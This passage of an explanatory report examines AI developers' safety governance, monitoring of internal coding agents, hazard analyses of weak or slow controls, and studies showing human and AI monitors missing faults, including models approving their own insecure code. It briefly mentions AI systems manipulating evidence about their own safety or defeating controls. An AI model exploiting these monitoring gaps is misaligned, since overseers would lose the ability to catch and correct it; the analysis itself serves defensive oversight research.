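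Anthropic puts much of the evidence for these decisions in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Company experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The officer and the chief executive then approve it and decide what it means for the company's models. If Anthropic finds between reports that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

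| Who | What they receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk assessments, major contracts, reports of breaches | Approve development and deployment; interpret the policy |
| Chief executive | Draft Risk Reports and colleagues' criticisms | Approve the reports jointly with the officer; propose changes to the policy |
| Board of directors | Approved Risk Reports; quarterly updates on reported breaches | Approve changes to the policy, and some Risk Reports |
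| Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help to choose the board | Approved Risk Reports and regular briefings | Approve some Risk Reports; request an outside review; approve the choice of reviewers |
| Employees | Risk Reports, which at least 200 of them see unredacted | Report suspected breaches, anonymously if they wish |
| Outside reviewer | Evidence of how the company followed its procedures, about once a year | Report on compliance |

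The policy protects people who complain. They can go to an executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer go to at least one board member. Anthropic (2026) notes in its changelog that staff can now also ask informally whether something might be a breach.

The checks on the decisions are weaker. The board and the Trust usually see a Risk Report after the officer and the chief executive have approved it. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. The yearly outside review covers procedure, not whether the decisions were right.

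A full outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and redactions keep readers from judging the conclusions. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request one in other cases. In July, the company narrowed an internal check by deciding that most staff with ordinary clearance will receive lightly redacted reports instead of the unredacted ones it had promised them. Anthropic says it made the change because it is growing and some of the information is highly sensitive.

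The policy names no deputy for the officer, and it does not specify who may withdraw a model at short notice.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) includes a Safety Advisory Group inside the company and a Safety and Security Committee of the board, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as a source on governance but mentions no officer or committee from it. All three frameworks call for stricter security as models become more capable.

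### Monitoring agents inside the company

Developers use their own models as coding agents, which write and run programs for staff in sessions that can last from a few minutes to a whole day. Carlucci and colleagues use the companies' accounts to piece together a three-stage process for monitoring these sessions. First, another AI model reads the record of a session, including the agent's written reasoning, the commands it ran and their results. Software then filters and summarises the sessions that this model flags. Finally, a small team of people reads some of the summaries and passes serious cases to staff who investigate incidents.

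OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes before review. Over five months, the monitor escalated roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or about 46 a week. Anthropic reported in April that it samples traffic at different rates for different kinds of work and that its staff review about thirty summaries a week.

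These figures do not show which company monitors better, because OpenAI counted alerts that it passed on for investigation and Anthropic counted summaries that people read. High coverage also does not guarantee detection. A monitor that reads 99.9% of the traffic could still miss many of the problems in it, just as the hospital's model can assess every patient and miss the ones who are deteriorating.

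The companies produced all of these numbers themselves, and both acknowledge gaps in their monitoring. Anthropic also said it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations would catch a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on internal monitoring, with evaluations of the automated monitor and a section on limitations.

### Reading the frameworks as a design

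Carlucci and colleagues asked whether methods from aviation and the chemical industry would find risks that model tests miss. They imagined a typical developer whose staff use an AI coding agent and reconstructed its controls from public documents. They studied the danger that people could no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

The hazard analysts decided not to estimate probabilities, because no catastrophe of this kind has occurred and they had no data for calculating a rate. They also rejected older methods used mainly to find broken parts, and chose three for studying how people, software and rules interact.

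Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming set out in a 2015 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is for systems that exist only as a description of how they are supposed to operate. Analysts break the description into control loops and record each loop's controller, control action, controlled process and feedback. They then check whether every loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether controllers that depend on one another coordinate.

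AI developers do not publish such a description, so the researchers wrote one from company frameworks, risk reports and existing laws. When these sources did not state who performs a task, the researchers recorded that information as missing instead of guessing, unless the practice was so common that its omission would mean little. They then compared the resulting requirements with research, whistleblowers' accounts and press investigations, and judged each one met, violated or unknown. They do not report how many requirements received each verdict, though these counts would have helped to separate real failings from gaps in the public record.

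The reconstruction has 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and the analysis found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public record is fairly detailed about access controls, automated monitors and code review. Most of the gaps in these areas concern whether a documented control is fast enough or has enough capacity, such as whether 30 minutes is soon enough for an agent that acts within seconds. Higher in the control structure, the analysts more often found no holder for a duty or no feedback at all.

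| Control action | Named holder | Specified feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on which sensitive resources the model can reach | None | None |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write quarterly summaries | None | None |
| Pause, restrict or reroute the use of a model | None | None |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | None | The incident, at an unspecified level of detail |
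| Decide how far to scale up models and their deployment | Executive safety officer | None |
| Allow temporary internal use before a full audit | Executive safety officer | None |

The first four rows list the control actions that no one is named to carry out. In the last two, the officer has authority, but the documents do not specify what information should guide its use. By the standard of the hospital's responsibility table, all six duties are incomplete.

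The analysts found a related gap in four mechanisms that enforce rules on the agent. Access controls limit the resources it can reach, and a list of permitted commands limits what it can run without approval. Automated tests check that code changes preserve certain security properties, and a sandbox confines the agent to a restricted computing environment. The documents describe each mechanism but not who writes the rules it enforces. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, and nobody has a published duty to notice when many small exceptions have together made the rules much looser, as happened with NASA's waivers before it lost the space shuttle Columbia.

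The executive safety officer can also expand a model's use by allowing it inside the company before a full audit, but no named controller has the matching power to reduce its use. However, in the researchers' own table, the same officer can "authorise or restrict" deployment when making decisions about scaling. The gap is therefore limited to models already in use, which is also when drift would appear.

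Employees can report worrying behaviour through an internal chat channel or anonymously, but the documents specify no way for them to learn what happened next. The monthly updates that Illinois requires would provide this information to employees of the developers its law covers.

### Unpublished owners

Carlucci and colleagues accept that developers may have assigned these duties without publishing the assignments. They claim only that outsiders cannot confirm this.

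The reply is convincing for the rules on access and sandboxes. A large developer almost certainly has security staff who write these rules, and good reason not to tell attackers who they are. The reply is less convincing for incident reports and quarterly summaries, because California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires them. A developer must report a safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. An attacker would learn little from a job title such as "head of security", and Anthropic already publishes the title of the person who holds most of its other duties.

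Anthropic's policy addresses part of the criticism by requiring the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve the assessment of catastrophic risk, including the risk from some internal models. The finding therefore applies less to Anthropic than to the imaginary developer. But Anthropic covers California's requirements in separate compliance documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that its compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

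Who can pause a model is harder to leave unpublished, because many people may need to find that person quickly. An engineer who sees an agent misbehaving at two in the morning has to know whom to call. A company can tell its engineers without telling the public, and it could let an auditor watch a practice shutdown as proof that the arrangement works.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay shows that the company's leaders can hold a model back, but a delay that a chief executive plans in advance is poor evidence that anyone can stop a running agent within minutes.

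### The stop command that comes too late

For the STPA part of the study, the researchers used a simpler control structure with three controllers. An oversight team supervises the software engineers, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. Both the team and the engineers can stop the agent. One of the eight hazards is a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual abilities or independence.

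The analysts give most attention to the case in which the oversight team orders the agent to stop after it has already produced harmful work. They trace this to four kinds of cause:

- The team recognises the problem, but the procedure for deciding takes too long.
- A warning exists but waits in a queue or is lost on the way.
- The warning reaches the team among so much routine data that nobody picks it out in time.
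- Automated systems have already taken up the harmful work and passed it on.

Any of these can happen without a component failing. Suppose an agent makes a harmful change five minutes into a six-hour session. If the monitor reads the session only when it ends, and review follows 30 minutes later, nobody looks at the change for almost six and a half hours, even though the monitor and the reviewers have met their 30-minute target. To know whether it can intervene in time, a company should therefore measure the delay from the agent's action, as the earlier time budget did.

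Stopping the agent will not remove harmful work that has already spread. The researchers therefore want the developer to audit everything the agent did while oversight lagged behind, and to repair the damage before letting the agent resume. This audit and repair is a further duty for somebody, and a different kind of work from stopping the agent.

The oversight team may also fail to stop the agent at all. Its members might assume that the engineer is handling the problem, or they might hesitate because a false alarm would count against them and interrupt their colleagues' work. Because the team and the engineer can both stop the agent, a developer has to decide which acts first and make clear that the other does not have to wait.

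Under the proposed safety constraint, oversight must detect a problem and intervene faster than the agent can take any action that affects safety. If oversight falls behind, the system should detect the lag and either slow the agent or hold its output until the reviewers catch up. This default is safer because slow review then delays the work instead of letting it through unexamined. The people waiting for the work will dislike the restriction, so they should not have the authority to lift it.

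To help produce the causes, an AI language model generated about 250 specific scenarios. The researchers checked these, and a separate copy of the model then grouped them into about 30 general types. The researchers warn that using the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered and that the list is probably incomplete.

### Controls that weaken while working as designed

The study also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel, a resilience engineering researcher, developed to analyze accidents that arise from ordinary variation in work. Analysts list the activities that keep a system going. For each, they identify what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what it uses up, what regulates it, and how much time it has. They then trace how a variation in one activity affects the others. "Resonance" occurs when several variations,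 each acceptable alone, combine to produce a dangerous outcome.

Four activities vary in the study's model: an engineer gives the agent a task and approves some of its steps; the agent writes and runs code; automated checks and a human reviewer decide whether the code is added to the company's shared codebase; and the monitoring system reads the session afterwards. Two background activities supply the computers and set the policies.

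The decision to accept code depends on the engineer's endorsement, the agent's work, the review rules and the monitor's risk score. However, the score may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the code, in which case monitoring can help find past problems but doesn't affect the decision.

The researchers describe four patterns in which these activities could weaken control together. In one, called correlated control drift, the same policies regulate the engineer, the agent, the reviewer and the monitor, so a change in the policies affects all four. Over months, people grant exceptions to permissions and remove alert rules that have never caught anything. The number of reviewers stays the same while agents submit more code. Each choice is reasonable, but people make all of them under pressure to work faster, and each one reduces the safety margin.

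An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose four safeguards each miss 10% of serious problems and fail independently of one another. All four will miss the same problem once in 10,000 times:

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001*

If each safeguard drifts until it misses 20% of problems, the chance that all four miss a given problem rises to 0.0016, sixteen times as high as before. Someone responsible for one safeguard would see only that its miss rate had doubled. If the safeguards tend to miss the same problems, perhaps because the monitor and the agent are similar AI models, the true figure will be higher.

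Public records contain changes that could add up in this way, though a single change doesn't prove that they have. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It lengthened the interval to six months and openly gave a sensible reason, that rushed tests were of lower quality. Someone would have to consider this change alongside every other one to judge whether the company's controls as a whole had become weaker.

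Anthropic's current policy partly assigns that task by requiring each Risk Report to discuss noteworthy changes in the company's safeguards since the previous report and what they mean for the overall risk. But a report that covers only changes since the previous one can miss small losses that add up over time. For this reason, the hospital tests every refit against its first approved version.

A model swap discontinuity occurs when a company gives its staff a new model, but its alert thresholds and its reviewers' habits are still based on the old one. Unlike drift, this change happens overnight and on a known date, so the company can make someone responsible for testing the monitor on the new model before anyone uses it, and for delaying the release if the monitor performs worse.

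Codebase saturation takes longer. An agent reads existing code before it writes more, and its own work gradually becomes part of what it reads. Eventually it will have written many of the tests and much of the documentation that people use to tell normal code from faulty code. If it tends to make a particular mistake, the tests may contain the same mistake. Keeping a set of tests that only people write and that the agent cannot change could slow this down.

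In rationale-anchored review, the agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. The reviewer reads the explanation first and then tends to check whether the code matches it, though whether the code should do this at all may matter more. The researchers think even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would be susceptible to this. A developer could test for the effect by having some reviewers judge the code before they see the explanation.

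FRAM does not fully fit this setting. Hollnagel intended it for analysts who watch people at work, but these researchers could work only from published descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. The method assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately tries to defeat its controls. It also assumes that technology is steadier than people, which the researchers had to drop because AI agents vary greatly from task to task. The researchers discarded two further patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

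### From a list of possibilities to regular measurement

The study is good evidence that the published frameworks leave important duties unassigned, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside the companies, because the researchers used only public documents and did not confirm that any of the patterns occurs in practice. They note that other analysts could derive a different control structure from the same documents. They do not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity because nobody outside the developers has the frequency data needed to do so.

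The developers have much of this information, so Carlucci and colleagues propose that regulators consider requiring regular figures on how the controls are working, as well as a description of the controls. The table lists the main figures and the problems each could reveal or miss.

| Proposed figure | What a change in it might reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agent activity that the monitors cover | New uses of agents outside monitoring | Problems the monitor reads but does not recognise |
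| Time from alert to intervention | An overloaded team or a slow decision procedure | Problems that never cause an alert |
| Volume of agent-written changes compared with reviewers' capacity | Less time for each review | Whether reviewers use their time well |
| Quality of a sample of reviews | Hurried or superficial review | Mistakes that the person checking the sample also makes |
| Number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandboxes | Gradual loosening of the rules | Rules that were too loose from the start |

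These figures would be most useful against correlated drift, since a regulator could see several of them worsening at once. None directly measures codebase saturation, so a developer might also report the share of its tests that agents wrote. A quarterly average could hide a mid-quarter model swap, so developers would need to give separate figures for each model. The proposal also sets no limits, and until somebody decides how many unreviewed changes are too many and who must then act, the figures provide feedback but don't create a complete monitoring duty.

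Full publication could help attackers, because the figures might show where monitoring is weak. The researchers suggest putting summaries in public safety reports and giving the complete data, in confidence, to a designated auditor, which could be a national AI safety institute or a firm under contract. A public institute would depend less on the developer's goodwill than a firm the developer pays, but it might struggle to hire people who understand the systems.

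A proper FRAM analysis requires watching the work, which an auditor who receives only numbers cannot do. Mathur reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a law that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access. These evaluators could check whether a reviewer actually reads the code and ask who has the authority to stop an agent that night.

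### When an AI component changes roles

Anyone who draws up a responsibility table assumes that each person or program in it has a settled role. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) found in *From Silos to Systems* that this assumption often fails for AI. They applied STPA to three systems: a statistical model in the Netherlands that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection; a learning program in Canada that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes; and the kind of image generator that artists use for storyboards.

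The hazard analysts' sources of information varied by case. For the sepsis model, they relied mainly on a published paper and a meeting with the model's developers. For the insulin program, they met monthly with two researchers for eight months. For the image generators, they interviewed eight people and held a workshop with fifteen.

In the sepsis case, the model's role depends on whether the hospital lets doctors use their own judgment. If doctors can weigh a warning against other signs, the warning is feedback and the doctor remains the controller. If the hospital requires them to act on every warning, the warning is a control action and the model is in effect controlling the doctor, even if everyone still calls it a decision-support tool. The software is the same in both situations, so testing the model alone would not reveal the difference.

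The same thing could happen to the nurse in charge, who reviews patients after an alert in the hospital's responsibility table. If the director of nursing, worried about missed patients, orders nurses to call a doctor after every alert, whatever they find, the nurse in charge no longer decides anything. The ward manager, who checks response times, may even see them improve, although nobody is judging whether the alerts make sense.

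The hospital would have to add a row for the model as a controller. The row would have to list a limit on what an alert can trigger, a person who can override it, and someone to check how often overrides were necessary. The hospital would also have to move responsibility for a needless or harmful call from the nurse, who could not refuse to make it, to the director who gave the order.

A written order at least gives the hospital an occasion to revise the table. Roles may also change without an order, if nurses gradually stop questioning the alerts. The table could include a new column stating whether whoever holds each duty may disregard the software, and the patient safety nurse could count how often anyone does. If the count falls almost to zero, either the model has become extremely accurate or the nurses have stopped using their judgement, and a review of past cases should show which.

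Rismani and colleagues also use the control structure to trace a harm back to the people who could have prevented it. A wrong diagnosis after a sepsis alert might come from gaps in the data, a poorly trained model, or a doctor who misunderstood the alert. It might also take two of these together, and correcting only one person's work would then leave part of the cause in place. They add a source of loss that they consider particular to AI, which arises when retraining, updates or wider use give a system new capabilities faster than an organisation revises its safeguards.

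Their evidence is three cases, and one researcher did most of the analysis. They did not test whether tables or diagrams that allow for changing roles prevent harm. They acknowledge that the method's flexibility lets a careless analyst leave out inconvenient people or institutions, and suggest that several analysts work separately and compare results.

Changing roles are particularly difficult for AI developers because similar models can fill several places in the structure at once. In the reconstruction by Carlucci and colleagues, the engineer controls the coding agent, which controls the code, while other advanced models monitor the agent and review what it writes. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which a model comments on an assessment of models like itself.

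Such a review may find real mistakes, but it adds little independence. Anthropic recommends that once AI systems can automate research, developers should consider whether those systems have manipulated much of the evidence about their own safety. A developer's responsibility table should therefore record which model, as well as which person, performs each duty. If the same model, or a closely related one, both performs a duty and checks it, the company needs a person with a separate source of information to make the final check.

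## Experiments on how well people and software monitor

Anyone who relies on a responsibility table assumes that the person or program named in each row will notice a fault when the feedback shows one. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades on people who watch machines, and researchers have more recently tested it on people who supervise AI agents and on AI models that check other models.

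### Long watches and reliable machines

According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on automation, people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours while they wait for rare and unpredictable signals. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement. Complacency is a separate problem, in which people check a machine too little because it usually works. Operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure. Both problems are risks in jobs like that of the safety driver in the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

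Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They explain it as a learned way of dividing attention. An operator who repeatedly checks a machine without finding a fault learns to pay more attention to other tasks, which saves effort but can lead the operator to miss a failure.

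*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a medical review, reports that people are least likely to catch the errors of decision-support software when the software has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when their shift is ending. In the hypothetical hospital, the nurse in charge at six in the morning may face all three conditions. The review also reports that clinicians defer to a machine most when it calls a case normal. The deterioration model in effect calls a patient normal whenever it gives no alert, even if it has missed that patient's deterioration.

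Knowing that a machine is unreliable may not keep a person attentive either. In the experiment reported in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was. Seeing a failure can lower trust, but sometimes only briefly. *How Can I Trust You?* measured 20 people's trust in an automated driving system at several points during a drive. Their trust fell after the first failure, but it was already rising again ten seconds after the second one ended. The time of measurement accounted for about a third of the variation in trust, a large effect.

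These findings support limiting a monitor's other duties during a watch. The hospital's ward manager already calls in staff when alerts exceed six per nurse per shift. This limit is mainly meant to protect the nurses' other patients, but it should also help the nurses question the alerts they receive. The patient safety nurse has no such limit, and her daily search for missed patients would be safer at the start of a shift, with nothing else scheduled for that hour.

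Rotation is harder to design because changing the person on watch deals with fatigue, but a rested nurse who has learned that the model is reliable will still trust it too much. To reduce complacency, researchers have tested periodically returning control from the machine to the operator. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this remedy as well established and reproduces its effect in a computer model of the operator. The hospital could have each ward assess its patients without the model for one shift a month, with extra staff. This would also give the nurses the practice they need for a rollback.

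### Two people with the same duty

Many organisations respond to a monitor's lapses by adding another monitor. Watson and Sides note in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries trust two-person checks, and may formally claim them in a safety case, despite a lack of supporting evidence.

How much a second monitor helps depends on how often it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose each of two monitors catches 80% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 20% of the faults the first missed, so the pair misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of all faults. If they have the same training and look at the same screen, the second may miss 60% of the faults the first missed, so the pair misses 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. That is three times as many missed faults, although each monitor still catches 80% on its own.

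Sharing the duty may also make each monitor less careful. The table adds two cases in which each catches only 65%.

| Each monitor catches | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses | Pair catches |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% (independent) | 96% |
| 80% | 60% | 88% |
| 65% | 35% (independent) | 88% |
| 65% | 60% | 79% |

In the last case, the pair does slightly worse than one careful person working alone.

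In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this loss of effort with 36 participants, nearly all students, in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. For about 48 minutes, the participants ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and monitored an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two instrument readings. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that the researchers would evaluate only the pair's joint performance.

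Participants working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, or 78%. Those with a partner checked 85, or 59%. The difference was statistically significant, and the working arrangement accounted for about 13% of the variation between people. Over the session, checking declined slightly among those with a partner and rose slightly among those working alone.

Together, the pairs covered 125 diagnoses. If lapses were independent, two people as diligent as those who worked alone would have covered about 137, and two people working at the lower rate seen in pairs would have covered about 120. The shortfall therefore seems to come from reduced effort, not from partners skipping the same diagnoses. Dividing walls and a ban on talking kept the partners' work separate. Colleagues who discuss a case before both approve it would probably skip the same diagnoses more often.

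Cymek and colleagues concluded that this "social loafing" can largely cancel the benefit of a second person, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the second person added nothing. The automation never failed during the session, so the experiment measured checking, not fault detection.

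Two later experiments did measure detection. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports that people who shared the duty found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and that the pairs together did no better than individuals. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an earlier experiment, also found that people who shared the duty loafed less when they expected individual feedback. These studies shared some researchers and used similar simulated tasks, so they are not fully independent replications. Linda Skitka and colleagues had already found in 2000 that crews made as many errors with automation as individuals did.

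An organisation can remedy this with little effort by recording who made each check and showing every checker their own results. In the hospital, the clinical safety officer rechecks 20 of the patient safety nurse's cases each month. For the officer to see results too, somebody would have to test those rechecks, perhaps by slipping in a few cases whose answers are already known.

The officer should also reach her own conclusion from the patient's records before she sees the nurse's. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, argue that people's effort in a backup role depends on how reliable they believe the rest of the system is. After two years of checking an excellent nurse, the officer has good reason to relax. Separate information guards against this only if it stays accurate when the main source fails. In simulated air traffic control, *The Impact of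 Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) found that adding a simpler aid to a more advanced one could help controllers when the advanced one failed, but having both could do harm if the simpler aid failed too.

### People supervising AI agents

The finished work that a coding agent gives its supervisor usually looks plausible. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an agent to do the coding. Two of the agent's six solutions were correct. Two had defects that made the automatic checks fail. The other two had silent defects, meaning that the solution passed the checks but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

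Participants readily noticed defects that failed a check but resolved only 28 of 71 silent ones, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. A manager would therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. Time spent was a better indicator, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

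Programming skill also helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An organisation should therefore choose a supervisor who understands the work, even if someone else is more familiar with the agent.

A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but its size is uncertain because only six people contributed to the lower figure.

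Feedback may have a more lasting effect. The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. Every participant received this feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

### The agent's own explanation

Developers often give supervisors a record of an agent's steps and reasons, assuming it will help them find mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested such records in three studies, each with 12 participants. The agent searched the web to answer questions, and in the last two studies participants judged whether its answers were right.

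The second study compared several summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, much as the hazard analysts expected in rationale-anchored review.

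For the final study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display and linked each item to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the existing display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in this table were calculated from the published averages.

| Result | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
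| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence in wrong answers accepted, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display, by 0.18 standard deviations, but this could easily be chance. The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. The display did not help participants recognise more wrong answers, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Their confidence rose by 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large effect, but with so few participants the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than twice that.

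The display's design helps explain the result. Its list of completed requirements came from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. A supervisor relying on that tick has no separate information about whether the requirement was met.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output cannot reliably catch its errors and that people must assess its actions while it works. The experiments suggest that supervisors who watch the process also need something outside the agent's account to compare it with, such as the patient's chart in the hospital or, for a coding agent, a test the supervisor wrote before seeing the code.

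*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three live experiments in which agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents working under a lead agent. The experiments had no comparison group. The figures also exclude errors that nobody noticed, so the true detection rates may be lower.

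### AI models as monitors

AI monitors do not get tired, but they do miss misbehaviour and raise false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compared many models and found that those with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms. The correlation was moderate (−0.54), so some models did better than others on both measures. Asking a monitor to give evidence for its verdict reduced misses for one kind of misbehaviour but sharply increased false alarms. Monitors still missed many cases in which flattery or bias had distorted a model's reasoning.

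A new monitor can behave differently from the one it replaces. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested several models as monitors on the same material. GPT-4o-mini missed little but often raised false alarms, while GPT-5-Nano, a later model from the same developer, missed more but rarely raised false alarms. A company that switched from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-Nano would get fewer alerts and might mistakenly conclude that its agents had become safer.

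Retesting after a model swap should therefore cover a change of monitor as well as a change of agent. By the approximation used in the hospital's earlier calculation, a tester needs about 110 known faults for an 80% chance of noticing that a monitor's detection rate has fallen from 80% to 70%. The tester also needs cases without faults to measure false alarms.

Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In one test in *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language models averaged 60.9% accuracy on a task that a 20-line program could do perfectly. The best model reached 70%, and more capable models did not do noticeably better, though nine models are too few to rule out a modest difference. When told what to compare, the models scored 99.7% or higher. An instruction to "look for anything unsafe" is therefore a poor way to assign a duty to an AI monitor. As with a human monitor, the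 assignment should state which feedback to check and what limit to check it against. If a short program can apply that limit, the program should do the check.

### Monitors related to what they monitor

Developers sometimes ask a model to check its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models on tasks such as judging whether code was correct or an action was risky. They kept the work the same and varied whether it appeared in the conversation as the model's own or as material from a user.

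The models tended to judge work more favourably when it appeared as their own. In the code test, the model rated a randomly chosen correct piece of code above a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time when it judged its code in a fresh conversation, but 89% of the time when it wrote and judged the code in a single response. In another test, monitors were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared as their own. Giving the models more time to reason did not consistently help.

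Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the work and often weak or absent when another model or a person had produced it. A developer that tests its monitor only on a fixed collection of other models' code may therefore overestimate how well the monitor will check its own code. The tests should include new work from the model in use, and the final check should take place in a separate conversation.

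A monitor that runs in a separate conversation may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question more often when they came from the same developer or had the same underlying architecture. Choosing a monitor from another developer should help, but more accurate models also shared more errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities increased.

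Neither result shows how much a particular monitor's mistakes overlap with a particular agent's, because models may share different mistakes when they review code or actions. The developer can measure overlap by collecting known faults that the first monitor missed and counting how many the second also misses. Without that count, the developer cannot tell whether its pair of monitors is closer to the 96% or the 88% in the earlier example.

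### Rare faults over many years

Most of these experiments showed people far more faults than they would meet at work. In the coding study, four of every six solutions were defective, and in the final display study half the answers were wrong, so participants had good reason to expect mistakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures.

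An alarm is also less likely to be genuine when faults are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound cases. If half the cases are faulty, there are 16 genuine alarms for each false one. If one case in a thousand is faulty, the same monitor will produce 80 genuine alarms and 4,995 false ones per 100,000 cases, or about 62 false alarms for each genuine one. People who review its alarms in that setting will learn that almost all of them are false.

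*Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) came closer to real conditions by studying one failure in a simulated air traffic control task. But a laboratory session cannot reproduce years of uneventful work, and participants know that researchers are watching. Linda Onnasch worked with Cymek on a study of people checking work alongside a robot. She says in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* that motivation tends to drop much more in long, routine shifts with little feedback. If she is right, the laboratory figures are too optimistic. Cymek adds that finding out would require studying skilled workers in their normal jobs.

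An organisation cannot easily measure from its own experience how often its monitors catch serious faults. If a serious fault occurs once in a thousand shifts, it will take about 20,000 shifts to collect twenty faults. Even if the monitors caught sixteen of those, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Planting harmless test faults would give results sooner, but if the tests are frequent, the monitors will come to expect them and may do better than they would when faults are rare.

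## Surveys and field studies of who monitors in practice

Researchers in laboratory studies told each participant what to monitor, but in a working organisation someone first has to assign that job. The evidence on whether anyone assigns it comes mainly from surveys, workshops and interviews. In most of these studies, people described their own organisations, and the researchers seldom checked the answers against records.

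### What practitioners told NIST

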